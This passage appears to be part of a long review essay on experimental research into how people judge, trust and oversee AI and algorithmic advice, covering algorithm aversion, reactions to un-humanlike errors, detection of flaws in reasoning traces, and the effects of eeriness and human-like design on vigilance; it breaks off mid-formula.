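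A third possible reason to avoid a machine is not understanding how it works. Logg and colleagues told participants almost nothing about the algorithm, but they still preferred its advice. Among the professionals and members of the public who answered the forecasting questions, those who said they were more familiar with algorithms took less advice from either source. Not understanding a machine may still matter after it makes a mistake, because someone who doesn't know why it erred can't tell whether it will err again.

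Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments consistently thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If people expect a machine to keep making a mistake that a person would learn to avoid, it is reasonable for them to count the mistake more heavily against the machine. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) supports this idea. In its five experiments, 1,167 people made financial or medical decisions, and they used an algorithm more when its label said that it learned.

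These explanations all concern how well the machine will perform, and none requires anyone to find it creepy. The results also differ from those in experiments on eeriness, where people who read that a robot had thoughts and feelings found it eerie before it had done anything. People accepted the statistical model until they saw its errors. Rejecting a machine because it has made mistakes is a response to evidence, even if people give the evidence too much weight.

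A feeling may still have influenced people's choices. Seeing the model perform made people less willing to bet on it, and the fall in their stated confidence explained only part of this drop. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, particularly if they had seen the model's errors. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that their question about confidence may have missed some of people's "disdain" for a model they had seen err. Disdain is different from eeriness, though, and the researchers did not include a scale for either.

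The trend over time also suggests that people's judgement of AI can differ from their feelings about it. Zehnle and colleagues found that responses improved most in people's opinions of AI's competence and performance. If feelings have changed more slowly, today's overseers may think a system competent and still find it unpleasant. Unease would be most useful to study in these people, because it would not simply reflect how reliable they think the system is.

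### Accepting more advice or better advice

Much of the practical research treats aversion to algorithms as a problem to remove. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 89 results from 32 experiments on ways to reduce it. On average, the methods reduced aversion by 0.23 standard deviations. Changes to the setting in which people encountered the algorithm had the largest effect, 0.55 standard deviations. Capogrosso and colleagues recommend further testing of two such changes: telling people how many others have found the algorithm useful, and describing the task in more objective terms.

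Both methods could make someone accept more advice without making her better at recognising which advice is right. That helps when the algorithm is much better than she is, as in the experiments on business students, but it can be harmful when her job is to catch the algorithm's errors. The average effect measures how much aversion fell, which doesn't show whether people accepted more good advice or more advice of any quality. But the number of satisfied users is the same for every output, so telling an overseer that number will most likely just raise her threshold for rejecting advice.

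The imaginary overseer checks 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, with a d′ of 1 and a threshold of 0. If hearing about satisfied users raises her threshold to 0.5, she accepts 135 more of the right outputs and 19 more of the wrong ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much more harm a missed error does than a false rejection, but an experimenter who counted only acceptances would report the 154 extra as a success.

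Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that letting people modify an imperfect algorithm's forecasts, even slightly, also makes them more likely to use it. This could help an overseer if she changes the forecasts that are wrong. But people accepted the algorithm even when they could hardly change its forecasts, so feeling in control may be enough to make them accept it, even if they have little power to correct its errors.

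The label about learning had a somewhat more selective effect. Once the advice was accurate enough, further improvements in accuracy increased people's use of the labelled algorithm more than their use of the unlabelled one. The label therefore seems to have made people more responsive to the adviser's overall accuracy, but not necessarily better at judging each piece of advice.

Another method, cognitive forcing, tries to improve that kind of judgement directly by making people think before they can accept a system's suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared three such designs with ordinary explanations in an experiment with 199 people. One design made people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third made them ask for it. People followed fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than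 with explanations alone, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most.

The designs may have both improved checking and annoyed people because they demanded effort. This is a simpler explanation than discomfort making people careful. Over-reliance could also have fallen because people distrusted all of the machine's advice.

Another method is to expose people to a system's failures during training. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people running a simulated industrial process with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though this did not entirely prevent people from following a false one. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, seeing failures led people to abandon the machine. The difference may be that Bahner's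 participants could look up the evidence for each diagnosis, so they could act on their suspicion without abandoning the aid.

A third method is to tell people after each case whether the AI was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies in which people worked with AI. They measured synergy, which is how much better the person and the AI did together than the better of the two did alone. In tasks where each answer is simply right or wrong, this is a demanding test of whether an overseer can tell when to accept the AI's answer, because accepting every answer only matches the AI's performance and rejecting every answer only matches her own.

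Only 10 of the 74 studies told people the correct answers. Synergy averaged 0.12 standard deviations in the results with this feedback and −0.17 in those without it, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers. Without feedback, the average was then −0.31, so people working with the AI did clearly worse than the better partner alone. With feedback, it was 0.30, though that estimate was uncertain. Berger and colleagues think explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right.

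None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so the studies that gave it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Feedback also has to arrive soon enough to be useful, and many overseers never get any. If odd reasoning does sometimes indicate error, an overseer without feedback has no way to learn when her unease is warranted.

### Wariness and accuracy when the guidance is poor

Of these experiments, *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing that suspicion of AI helps people judge its advice. In the study, 295 people judged whether each of 80 faces was a photograph of a real person or a synthetic image. Half the faces were real. Beside each face was a prediction, supposedly from an AI system for some participants and from humans for others. The researchers had made up the predictions so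 that exactly half were right, and did not tell participants this.

On average, people agreed with 30.3 of the 40 right predictions and 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones. Agreement did not differ significantly between predictions attributed to AI and those attributed to humans. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, relying on it when it was useful and disregarding it otherwise.

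Participants could have produced these figures without any strategy. In an earlier study, people classified similar faces without guidance and got 67 per cent right. Someone with that accuracy who ignored the predictions would still agree with about 27 of the right ones and 13 of the wrong ones. The guidance therefore seems to have made people agree with three or four more of the right predictions and about four more of the wrong ones. Their accuracy with guidance was 66 per cent, no better than without it. This comparison relies on a different group of people, but it suggests that participants gave the guidance some weight overall and, beyond judging the faces themselves, did little to distinguish right predictions from wrong ones.

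After the task, participants answered a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI. Those who disagreed more with its negative statements about AI had a lower d′. In the group with AI guidance, each extra point of disagreement on the five-point scale went with a d′ lower by 0.19, compared with an average of 0.87. A person one point warier than average would classify two or three more of the 80 faces correctly.

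Pearson and colleagues counted a hit when someone was right with correct guidance and a false alarm when someone was wrong with incorrect guidance. In both cases the person had agreed with the guidance. Their d′ therefore measures how well people told correct guidance from incorrect guidance, which is what an overseer has to do, although they describe it as the ability to tell real faces from synthetic ones. Their c measures how readily people agreed with the guidance.

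Warier people discriminated better. They were not simply rejecting more, since attitudes to AI did not predict response bias (c). This pattern fits appropriate scepticism rather than blanket distrust. The link between attitude and d′ remained after controlling for how much people said they had used the guidance.

The questionnaire comes closer to measuring unease than most measures used in research on advice. Its negative half includes the statement "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister" and, according to *The use of artificial intelligence in a military context*, another about shivering with discomfort at the thought of AI's future uses. But it also includes more factual complaints, such as that AI "is used to spy on people", an example given in the *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*. A participant could score as wary because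 AI makes her uneasy or because she has read about surveillance, and we can't tell from the score which of these went with better judgement.

The researchers also did not assign attitudes at random. People who know a lot about synthetic images might be both better at recognising them and more worried about AI. Skill at judging faces could also have caused the wariness, because participants filled in the questionnaire after seeing 80 predictions, half of them wrong. Those who were good at judging faces would have noticed more of the errors, which could have lowered their opinion of AI.

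That explanation would also account for why the link was significant among people who thought the predictions came from AI but not among those who thought they came from humans. This difference may be due to chance, since a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other do not prove that the groups differ.

If wariness did improve people's judgement, it probably did so by making them look harder at the faces or pay less attention to the predictions. The predictions were no more accurate than a coin toss, so ignoring them was the best policy available. Participants who said they had ignored them got 70 per cent of the faces right, compared with 62 per cent for those who said they had always used them.

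Few organisations would deploy a system that was wrong half the time, and wariness may be less useful with a more accurate one. Pearson and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which simulated facial recognition software greatly improved people's performance at matching faces, especially if they had a favourable opinion of the software.

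## Experiments on un-humanlike mistakes and on reading machine reasoning

In most experiments on machine advice, people saw an answer without any reasoning, and the machine's mistakes looked much like human ones. Other experiments have tested mistakes that no competent person would make, or flaws hidden in several sentences of fluent reasoning. These come closest to the experience of reading a machine's argument that seems subtly wrong in manner. None measured eeriness, so we can only infer what people felt from what they noticed, trusted and paid for.

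### Why easy mistakes are poor evidence about machines

It makes sense to judge a person harshly for an easy mistake. Suppose a competent bookkeeper adds up 1 per cent of columns wrongly, and an incompetent one 20 per cent. On difficult tax questions, the competent one is wrong 40 per cent of the time and the incompetent one 70 per cent. An employer thinks a new bookkeeper is equally likely to be either. After one wrong sum, the chance that she is competent falls from 50 per cent to about 5 per cent. After one wrong tax answer, it falls only to about 36 per cent.

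Now suppose a machine's errors are unrelated to what people find hard. A good machine gets 18 per cent of questions wrong, whether easy or hard, and a bad one gets 40 per cent wrong. A single error lowers the chance that the machine is good from 50 to 31 per cent, whether the error was in a sum or a tax question.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people judge machines as if they were bookkeepers. They call this human projection and write it as a formula:

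perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

Here λ is the degree of projection. At λ = 0, a person judges the machine by its own pattern of strengths, and at λ = 1, she assumes it struggles with whatever people struggle with.

In one experiment, people and a 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 414 school mathematics questions. People got 67 per cent right and ChatGPT 82 per cent, but ChatGPT got about a fifth of the questions wrong at every level of difficulty. Other participants expected it to get about 90 per cent of the easiest questions right and 65 per cent of the hardest. That model is long obsolete, but the experiment was about people's expectations, which may have changed less.

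Participants then saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one question and revised their prediction of its chances on another. Failing an easy question lowered the prediction more than failing a hard one did, but the researchers' estimates imply a difference of only about five percentage points. Succeeding on a hard question raised it about 13 points more than succeeding on an easy one. Successes on hard questions therefore seem to have distorted people's expectations more than failures on easy ones did.

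Stranger mistakes had a clearer effect. Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData, answers parents' questions by matching them to answers that people have already checked, and it sometimes picks the wrong one. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, it may make a reasonable error and explain where in the car to install the seat, or an unreasonable one and discuss brands of baby food. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real errors of one kind or the other, chosen to be equally useless. Trust fell 75 per cent further after the unreasonable errors. Of the parents who saw unreasonable errors, 39 per cent then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49 per cent of those who saw reasonable ones.

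Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, and it made strange errors because it measured the similarity between texts differently from a human reader. The parents who lost the most trust therefore inferred too much from the strangeness. But very strange errors are also easy to catch, and do little damage if somebody is checking. A parent who asks about car seats and gets an answer about baby food knows at once that it is wrong.

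An overseer who doubts everything a system produces after seeing an un-humanlike error distrusts it too broadly, unless such errors tend to come with others that she can't see, as they sometimes might. If a model misreads a drug's name in a way that no pharmacist would, its overseer has good reason to recheck the other names but less reason to doubt its arithmetic.

### Noticing mistakes and overreacting to them

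People may also think less of a system that fails at easy tasks simply because they notice more of its failures. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) showed people 30 sentences from shoppers' descriptions of what they wanted, each labelled as being about a jacket or a laptop. A sentence that mentioned pockets and a hood was easy to classify, while "I am going to buy a new cheap one" was impossible to classify.

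Three groups, each of 45 people, saw labels that were wrong for 8 of the 30 sentences, so the true accuracy was always 73 per cent. On average, people estimated the accuracy at 66 per cent when the errors were on easy sentences, 73 per cent when they were on difficult ones, and 78 per cent when they were on impossible ones.

These estimates mostly reflect the errors participants had noticed. They rejected nearly all the wrong labels on easy sentences but accepted more than half of those on impossible ones, and some said they agreed with the label when in doubt. The group that saw easy errors had agreed with 64 per cent of all the labels, close to its estimate of 66 per cent, so it does not seem to have given the easy errors extra weight. Participants also did not know whether a person or a machine had chosen the labels, so they were not reacting to an alien mind.

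In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants knew they were judging an AI, which had to spot people near railway tracks. Missing someone who was barely visible lowered their rating of the AI by about 30 points. Missing someone a human would easily have seen lowered it by about another 12. Participants thus penalised un-humanlike misses more heavily, but most of the penalty was for missing anyone at all.

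### Paying to use an uneven tool

AI researchers often call the boundary of what AI systems can do a "jagged frontier", because the systems fail at some tasks that people find easy and succeed at others that people find hard. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether this unevenness discourages people from using a tool. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI to draw diagrams from written requests. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones.

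Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents each time it succeeded. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. People therefore do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth, so someone who expects the tool to succeed 60 per cent of the time should bid about 30 cents.

Bids averaged $0.27 after one error in ten attempts, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. If the new tasks resemble the old ones, going from one error to five makes an attempt worth 20 cents less, but bids fell by only 6 cents.

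The researchers preregistered the prediction that errors on easy diagrams would lower bids more than errors on hard ones. Bids averaged $0.23 after easy errors and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference that chance could easily explain, though an effect of two or three cents is still possible. Easy errors did lower people's questionnaire ratings of how useful they found AI, so these errors may have changed opinions without much changing what people would pay.

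The parents' reaction to Dewey does not necessarily conflict with this result, because the two experiments involved different kinds of mistake. Dewey's worst errors were bizarre however hard the question was. A failed drawing of three boxes in a row is disappointing but not very alien.

Anthis and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing two properties of a pattern of errors. It has alignment if it matches the user's expectations, and clarity if the user can see it clearly. A tool can have both without resembling a person. People rely on calculators without hesitation because everyone knows they do superhuman arithmetic and can't do much else. In the experiment, failures on simple diagrams defied expectations but were about as easy to spot as failures on complex ones. The researchers expect people to be more put off by errors that have no visible pattern or that depend on something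 inconspicuous, such as unusual characters in a label, but they have not yet tested this.

For an overseer, a clear pattern of mistakes is more useful than a familiar one. If she knows that a tool often gets simple diagrams wrong, she can spend her time checking those. A feeling that the tool is unlike a person doesn't help her decide what to check.

Participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI did react to easy errors. They bid significantly less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. After five easy errors, they also bid nine cents less than people who followed AI regularly. The researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, but they hadn't predicted this result, and it appeared only with five errors. A plausible explanation is that people who follow AI have already heard that it fails at simple things. If so, experienced overseers would be the least likely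 to be startled by such a failure.

### Expecting too much after a success

Uneven competence can also mislead people when they see nothing wrong. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected nearly 19,000 examples of how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they did not revise it.

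The researchers used these data to build a model of people's beliefs, and compared its predictions with the actual answers of eight language models. GPT-4 matched expectations best if users relied on a language model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong, but worst if they relied on it only when 99 per cent sure, because mistakes then counted far more. The larger models did well enough to make people overconfident about what else they could do. One of them, Llama 2, calculated an economic quantity correctly and then got a basic arithmetic question wrong.

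The differences at the 99 per cent level were tiny (GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model 0.392, on a scale from 0 to 1), and all eight models are now old, so the result is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement of today's systems. But the habit behind it also appears in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), where people expected an AI's different abilities to go together even after seeing evidence that they didn't.

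Dreyfuss and Raux found that making the AI seem human-like made this habit more harmful. In their experiment, 117 people repeatedly assigned mathematics problems to either a human or an AI and saw whether the choice succeeded. The AI solved 66 per cent of both the easy and the hard problems, while humans solved 78 per cent of the easy ones and 23 per cent of the hard ones, so it was best to use the AI only for the hard problems. The AI was presented to half the participants as "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and appeared to type out its answers, and to the other half as a "black box".

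After 60 problems, 34 per cent of the people working with Morgan chose the AI for everything, compared with 15 per cent of those working with the black box. People with the black box were also more likely to choose the best division of labour (73 per cent, against 55 per cent with Morgan). In an earlier, larger sample, fewer people with the black box again chose the AI for everything, but they were no more likely to choose the best division. The researchers think many people in that sample had misjudged which problems were harder for humans.

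The black box improved people's judgement without any need to unsettle them. It made them less likely to assume that an AI that can do hard problems must be good at easy ones. A short list of the system's known weaknesses might protect an overseer in the same way, but these experiments did not test that.

### Flaws that readers miss in a reasoning trace

People who read a machine's reasoning can check its steps as well as its answer. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 800 people each evaluate one example. Each participant saw a picture with a short description of a social situation, followed by an AI's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Participants then reported whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and how much they would trust the system to make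 similar judgements.

The researchers started with reasoning they had checked for flaws. They left some of it intact and damaged the rest by deleting an important step, making one step contradict another, or inventing a detail that was not in the picture. They edited the text around each change so that it nearly always remained coherent.

Readers reported an error in 69 per cent of the chains of reasoning with a contradiction, 66 per cent of those with an invented detail, and 39 per cent of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5 per cent of the sound chains. These rates imply a d′ of about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for invented details and 0.7 for missing steps.

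Omissions are the flaw one might most hope unease would help readers notice. An argument that dwells on the obvious and hurries past the difficult part looks odd, and the hurried part may lack a necessary step. But readers have no text to point to when a step is missing, as they do when two sentences contradict each other. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common error in the unaltered reasoning of six models. They accept that some readers may have considered the deleted steps too obvious to need stating, which could explain part of the low detection rate.

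Readers' trust depended heavily on the verdict. Half the verdicts matched the situation's label in the source collection, and half went against it. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 3.10 when contradictory reasoning led to the right verdict and 1.97 when sound reasoning led to the wrong one. Across all readers, the correlation between trust and agreement with the verdict was 0.82.

The verdict also changed how people judged the reasoning itself. When the verdict was right, people reported errors in 4 per cent of sound chains and 55 per cent of contradictory ones. When it was wrong, they reported errors in 27 and 82 per cent. Their ability to tell the two kinds of chain apart (d′) fell from about 1.9 to 1.5, and their threshold for reporting an error fell from about 0.8 to just below 0. Disagreement made readers more suspicious of good and bad reasoning alike. This is somewhat reasonable,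 because someone who is sure that a conclusion is wrong can infer that the reasoning contains a mistake. The labels recorded annotators' moral opinions, so a "wrong" verdict was one that differed from those opinions rather than from an established fact.

The experiment roughly tests whether people sense a flaw that they cannot identify. If they do, readers who missed an error should have trusted the system a little less than readers of sound reasoning did. Trust averaged 3.12 among readers who missed the error and 3.23 among readers of sound reasoning, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among readers who reported the error, it averaged 1.99.

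Readers who missed the flaw showed no obvious sign of unease, but this test could have failed to detect a faint one. People who agreed with the verdict were less likely to report errors and more likely to trust the system, which could have hidden a small loss of trust among those who missed the flaw. The altered text also read smoothly, while a real model's reasoning may be odd in more than one way.

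Tone did affect how suspicious people were. The researchers reworded the reasoning to sound hesitant, neutral or confident, choosing the tone at random. People reported errors in 50 per cent of the hesitant chains, 47 per cent of the neutral ones and 41 per cent of the confident ones. Trust hardly changed. These averages seem to include chains without flaws, so they don't show whether confident wording made people worse at recognising flaws or only less willing to report them. Either way, a few words such as "obviously", which had nothing to do with whether the reasoning was sound, changed how critically people read it.

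Park and colleagues also gave the checking task to AI models, and the results suggest that asking generally about errors is a poor way to find missing steps. An AI judge caught 31 per cent of the omissions when asked a general question about errors, and 79 per cent when given a description of the types of error to look for. It wrongly reported errors in 20 per cent of the sound chains both times, so the description improved its discrimination. When the researchers asked specifically about missing steps, the judge caught 90 per cent but rejected half the sound chains, and its discrimination (d′) fell from about 1.6 to 1.3. They did not test these instructions on people, but that would be easy to do.

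### Whether more explanation improves judgement

Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wording can therefore be a useful warning if it varies with the chance of error, but in Park and colleagues' experiment it varied at random, so it could only distract.

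Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation in a setting where readers could not easily check the answer themselves. High school graduates judged an AI's answers to eight very difficult science and mathematics problems, half of which it had got wrong. They earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each of five groups saw different material, and the researchers' figures imply the following rates:

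| What readers saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Explanation of why the answer is right | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read the full reasoning trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the correct answers than people who saw only the answer, but just 2 points more of the wrong ones. These figures only partly support the study's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. If the trace had only persuaded people, acceptance of wrong answers should have risen much more.

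The trace did not help anyone reject a wrong answer. If something in the flawed traces seemed off to readers, they did not act on it. Only arguments for and against an answer noticeably reduced acceptance of wrong answers, perhaps because they gave readers a specific objection to consider. Each group had only 25 people, so even that reduction could be due to chance.

Other experiments suggest that specific clues work better than additional prose. Palod and colleagues cite *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) as showing that explanations increased reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike. Reliance on incorrect answers fell when the response linked to sources or contained inconsistencies. Inconsistencies make a response look wrong on the page, and people made good use of that clue.

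Explanations sometimes make people both more accurate and more confident. In a study in *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions with and without a model's explanations, and the explanations raised their accuracy by 29 per cent and their confidence by 25 per cent. If most of the explanations were right, the volunteers could have improved this much by believing all of them, so the result doesn't show that they could recognise a bad one.

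Making people doubt a model does not necessarily make them rely on it less. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface for answering questions about research papers that matches each of a model's claims with evidence. Users trusted the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but how much they relied on it did not change significantly.

### Correct reasoning that is unpleasant to read

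In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked readers about frustration, which was the closest they came to measuring discomfort. They trained four smaller models to answer questions about which events overlapped in time, using raw traces from DeepSeek R1 (a reasoning model known for its long-winded working), summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, and short traces assembled by a program. Separate groups of 25 people then each read one kind of trace and rated it.

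Training on the raw traces produced the most accurate models in three of the four cases, but people found these traces the hardest to follow. The raw traces scored 3.46 out of 5 for how well readers could follow each step without confusion. The program's traces, which were the easiest to read, scored 4.84 but were among the least useful for training. The raw traces also scored 4.58 for how frustrated, stressed and annoyed readers felt, while the other kinds scored between 2.04 and 2.42.

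The researchers had selected R1 traces that ended in the right answer, so readers were apparently frustrated by successful reasoning. The study had no comparable set of traces that ended in wrong answers, so it can't show whether those would have been more frustrating. But an overseer who treated this frustration as a warning would have rejected many correct answers.

Bhambri and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models performed better after training on incorrect reasoning paired with correct solutions. A model's reasoning trace may not faithfully record how it reached its answer, so even a real mistake in the trace is weaker evidence against the answer than a mistake in a human proof would be. The mistake still matters if the overseer has to approve the reasoning itself, as a journal referee does.

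OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users summaries instead of raw reasoning traces, according to Palod and colleagues. Readers in Bhambri and colleagues' study found the summaries much less frustrating than the raw traces. But in Palod and colleagues' experiment, which also used R1, people who read summaries judged answers only slightly more accurately than people who saw no reasoning, while those who read the raw traces did as well as any group. The tasks differed and the groups were small, but the summaries, though less frustrating, were no more useful than the raw traces for judging answers.

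## Experiments on familiarity and human-like design

If unease keeps overseers careful, they could become less careful as they get used to a system, or when designers make its manner more agreeable. They would then let more mistakes through, even if the system made no more than before. Researchers have tested several times whether unease fades, but they have rarely checked whether people then rely on the machine more.

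### Repeated contact with a robot

In *Persistence of the uncanny valley* (2015), Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues had 58 Japanese students talk to a robot three times in about an hour. Some met Geminoid HI-2, an android copy of a real man. To make sure it seemed uncanny, the researchers gave it a childlike synthetic voice and jerky movements. Others met Robovie R2, which looks like a machine. The first conversation was small talk. In the other two, the robot interviewed the student for a job and reacted to the answers either approvingly or rudely.

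On a five-point scale, average eeriness fell from 3.25 after the first conversation to 3.11 after the third. The researchers concluded that repeated contact is enough to reduce eeriness, but the fall was small and could be due to chance (p = 0.08). They also timed students as they sorted words such as "freaky" and "automaton". This test was meant to reveal automatic associations, and it showed no change. The gap in eeriness between the android and the machine-like robot stayed about the same.

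An hour may be too short to get used to an android. In *I Can See it in Your Eyes*, Perugia, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues (2021) spread three sessions over about two weeks. Their 52 participants, from a master's course in computer science, played a game with Furhat, a robot head with a face projected onto its mask from inside. The participant described a country on a map, and the robot tried to guess which one. On a seven-point scale, discomfort fell from 2.02 after the first session to 1.77 after the second and 1.64 after the third, and this time the fall was clearly significant.

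However, participants felt little discomfort to begin with. The researchers had blended a human face with a mechanical one to make some versions of the robot uncanny, but participants found the blend no more uncomfortable than the other faces. The study therefore shows that mild discomfort can fade over a few weeks, but it is much weaker evidence about a machine that people find really eerie.

People's ratings of the robot's competence hardly changed over the three sessions, averaging 4.92, 5.13 and 4.86, while their discomfort fell. *The persistence of first impressions* (2021) reports a similar experiment with 49 people, in which ratings of competence settled fastest and ratings of threat fluctuated most. People seem more likely to take advice when they think the adviser is capable, as they were in Colombatto and colleagues' quiz. If so, an overseer could stop feeling uneasy about a system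 without accepting any more of its work.

None of these experiments tested that. Furhat's partners were teaching the robot, and the android was assessing the student, so nobody had any advice to accept or reject. Scores in the map game rose from 22.7 to 30.6 points, but practice or what the robot had learned about the map could explain the increase.

Perugia and colleagues also tracked where people looked. Those who looked at the robot less during small talk found it more uncomfortable, although gaze accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in discomfort. During the game, those who looked at the robot more scored lower. The researchers suggest that a less likeable robot might suit joint work better because it would distract people less. This is a guess, since they did not show that liking the robot made people look at it during the game.

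A proper test would compare an eerie adviser with an ordinary one over several sessions, with both giving some right and some wrong advice in each session. The test needs the ordinary adviser because people can grow careless with any machine, as the crew of the *Royal Majesty* did with their navigation system. If people checked the eerie adviser less over time, that alone would not show that their fading unease was the cause.

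### Removing a bad feeling and adding a good one

Repeated contact with Furhat mainly took away a bad feeling. Designers often add a good feeling instead, through a friendly name, a warm voice or an encouraging manner. Either change might make people accept more of a machine's work, but for different reasons.

The imaginary overseer with a d′ of 1 checks 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong. If unease lowers her threshold to −0.5, she rejects 84 of the wrong outputs and 450 of the right ones. If she gets used to the system and her threshold returns to 0, she rejects 69 wrong outputs and 278 right ones. She catches fewer errors, but unease no longer makes her suspicious of all the work. If the system's charm then raises her threshold to 0.5, she rejects only 50 wrong outputs and 143 right ones, and she is lenient for a reason unrelated to the work. An experiment that compared only an eerie system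 with a charming one could not separate the effect of losing the unease from the effect of the charm.

Eeriness and liking are fairly separate feelings. In Złotowski and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between them was only −0.13. Students liked the machine-like robot much more when it was polite (4.15 out of 5) than when it was rude (3.26), but politeness made no significant difference to how much they liked the android. Still, a single design choice can affect both feelings, since the students also found the polite robots slightly less eerie than the rude ones.

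In *The Influence of Robot Personality on the Development of Uncanny Feelings* (2021), Paetzel-Prusmann, Perugia and Castellano had visitors to a science museum play the geography game with a Furhat that was either optimistic and encouraging or impatient and provocative. They concluded that perceiving a robot as agreeable, emotionally stable and conscientious can weaken uncanny feelings. But an encouraging manner is not evidence that a robot knows geography, and an overseer who liked the robot more because of it would be no better at spotting its wrong guesses.

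It is also possible that unease about a machine's looks does not protect people from being misled. In two experiments in the thesis *Do not fear your robot overlords*, people watched a video of a crime and then read a witness statement containing misleading information, supposedly prepared by a robot that looked human, mechanical or like a blend of the two. The robot's appearance made no difference to how far the statement misled people, even when the researchers drew attention to how much people trusted it. If a near-human face does not protect readers from false statements, designers could replace it with a more pleasant one without making readers less accurate. But nothing about the statement's wording was odd, and readers might be more careful if the text itself were strange.

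### A car called Iris

In a well-known experiment on adding human qualities to a machine, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014, *The Mind in the Machine*) assigned 100 people to one of three versions of a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car. Others had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features. The rest had the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender (female), and a recorded human voice that explained its features.

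On the second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit the participant's car. The researchers designed the crash to be unavoidable, and only one person, driving the ordinary car, avoided it. They measured trust with a questionnaire, the change in heart rate after the crash, and student raters' judgments of how startled participants looked on video. Overall, participants trusted Iris about half a standard deviation more than the nameless self-driving car and blamed Iris less for the crash.

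This extra trust showed mainly in people's physical reactions. Those with Iris were clearly calmer in the crash than those in the nameless car, but their answers to the questions about trust did not differ significantly. The researchers count calmness as trust in behaviour, but it is not the same as reliance, which would mean leaving the car in control when one could take the wheel. In this crash, taking the wheel would have made no difference. A pleasant voice might also relax people without improving their opinion of the car's driving.

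Waytz and colleagues argue that people trusted Iris because they saw more of a mind in it, and their statistical analysis supports this. However, they measured perceived mind by asking how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. These questions are close to asking how well the car could drive, so it isn't surprising that the answers correlated with trust.

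The human-like design in this experiment gave people a good impression of the car, probably without removing an existing bad one. People liked Iris no more than the nameless car, on a measure that included how comfortable they felt driving. Participants did not rate eeriness, but a self-driving car without a face or a name was unlikely to be very eerie.

Iris drove exactly as well as the nameless car, so its performance didn't justify the extra trust. But people may have trusted the nameless car too little, so they didn't necessarily trust Iris too much. In Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2*, Epley says that General Motors funded the research and that the carmakers' main challenge was whether they could "get people to use it". Somebody whose car drives better than she does would benefit from using it more. But a name and a voice don't help a safety driver, whose job is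 to watch for the car's mistakes, know when to take over.

### Trust that survives mistakes

Human likeness may also affect how well trust survives a machine's mistakes. *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments in which people received advice from a computer, an animated character or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust held up better with the more human-like advisers, an effect the researchers call trust resilience. The difference was larger when people were less certain, but it largely disappeared when the advisers tried to repair trust as a person might.

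Whether resilience is good depends on why the mistake happened. Suppose an overseer keeps an estimate of how often a system is right and revises it after each output:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

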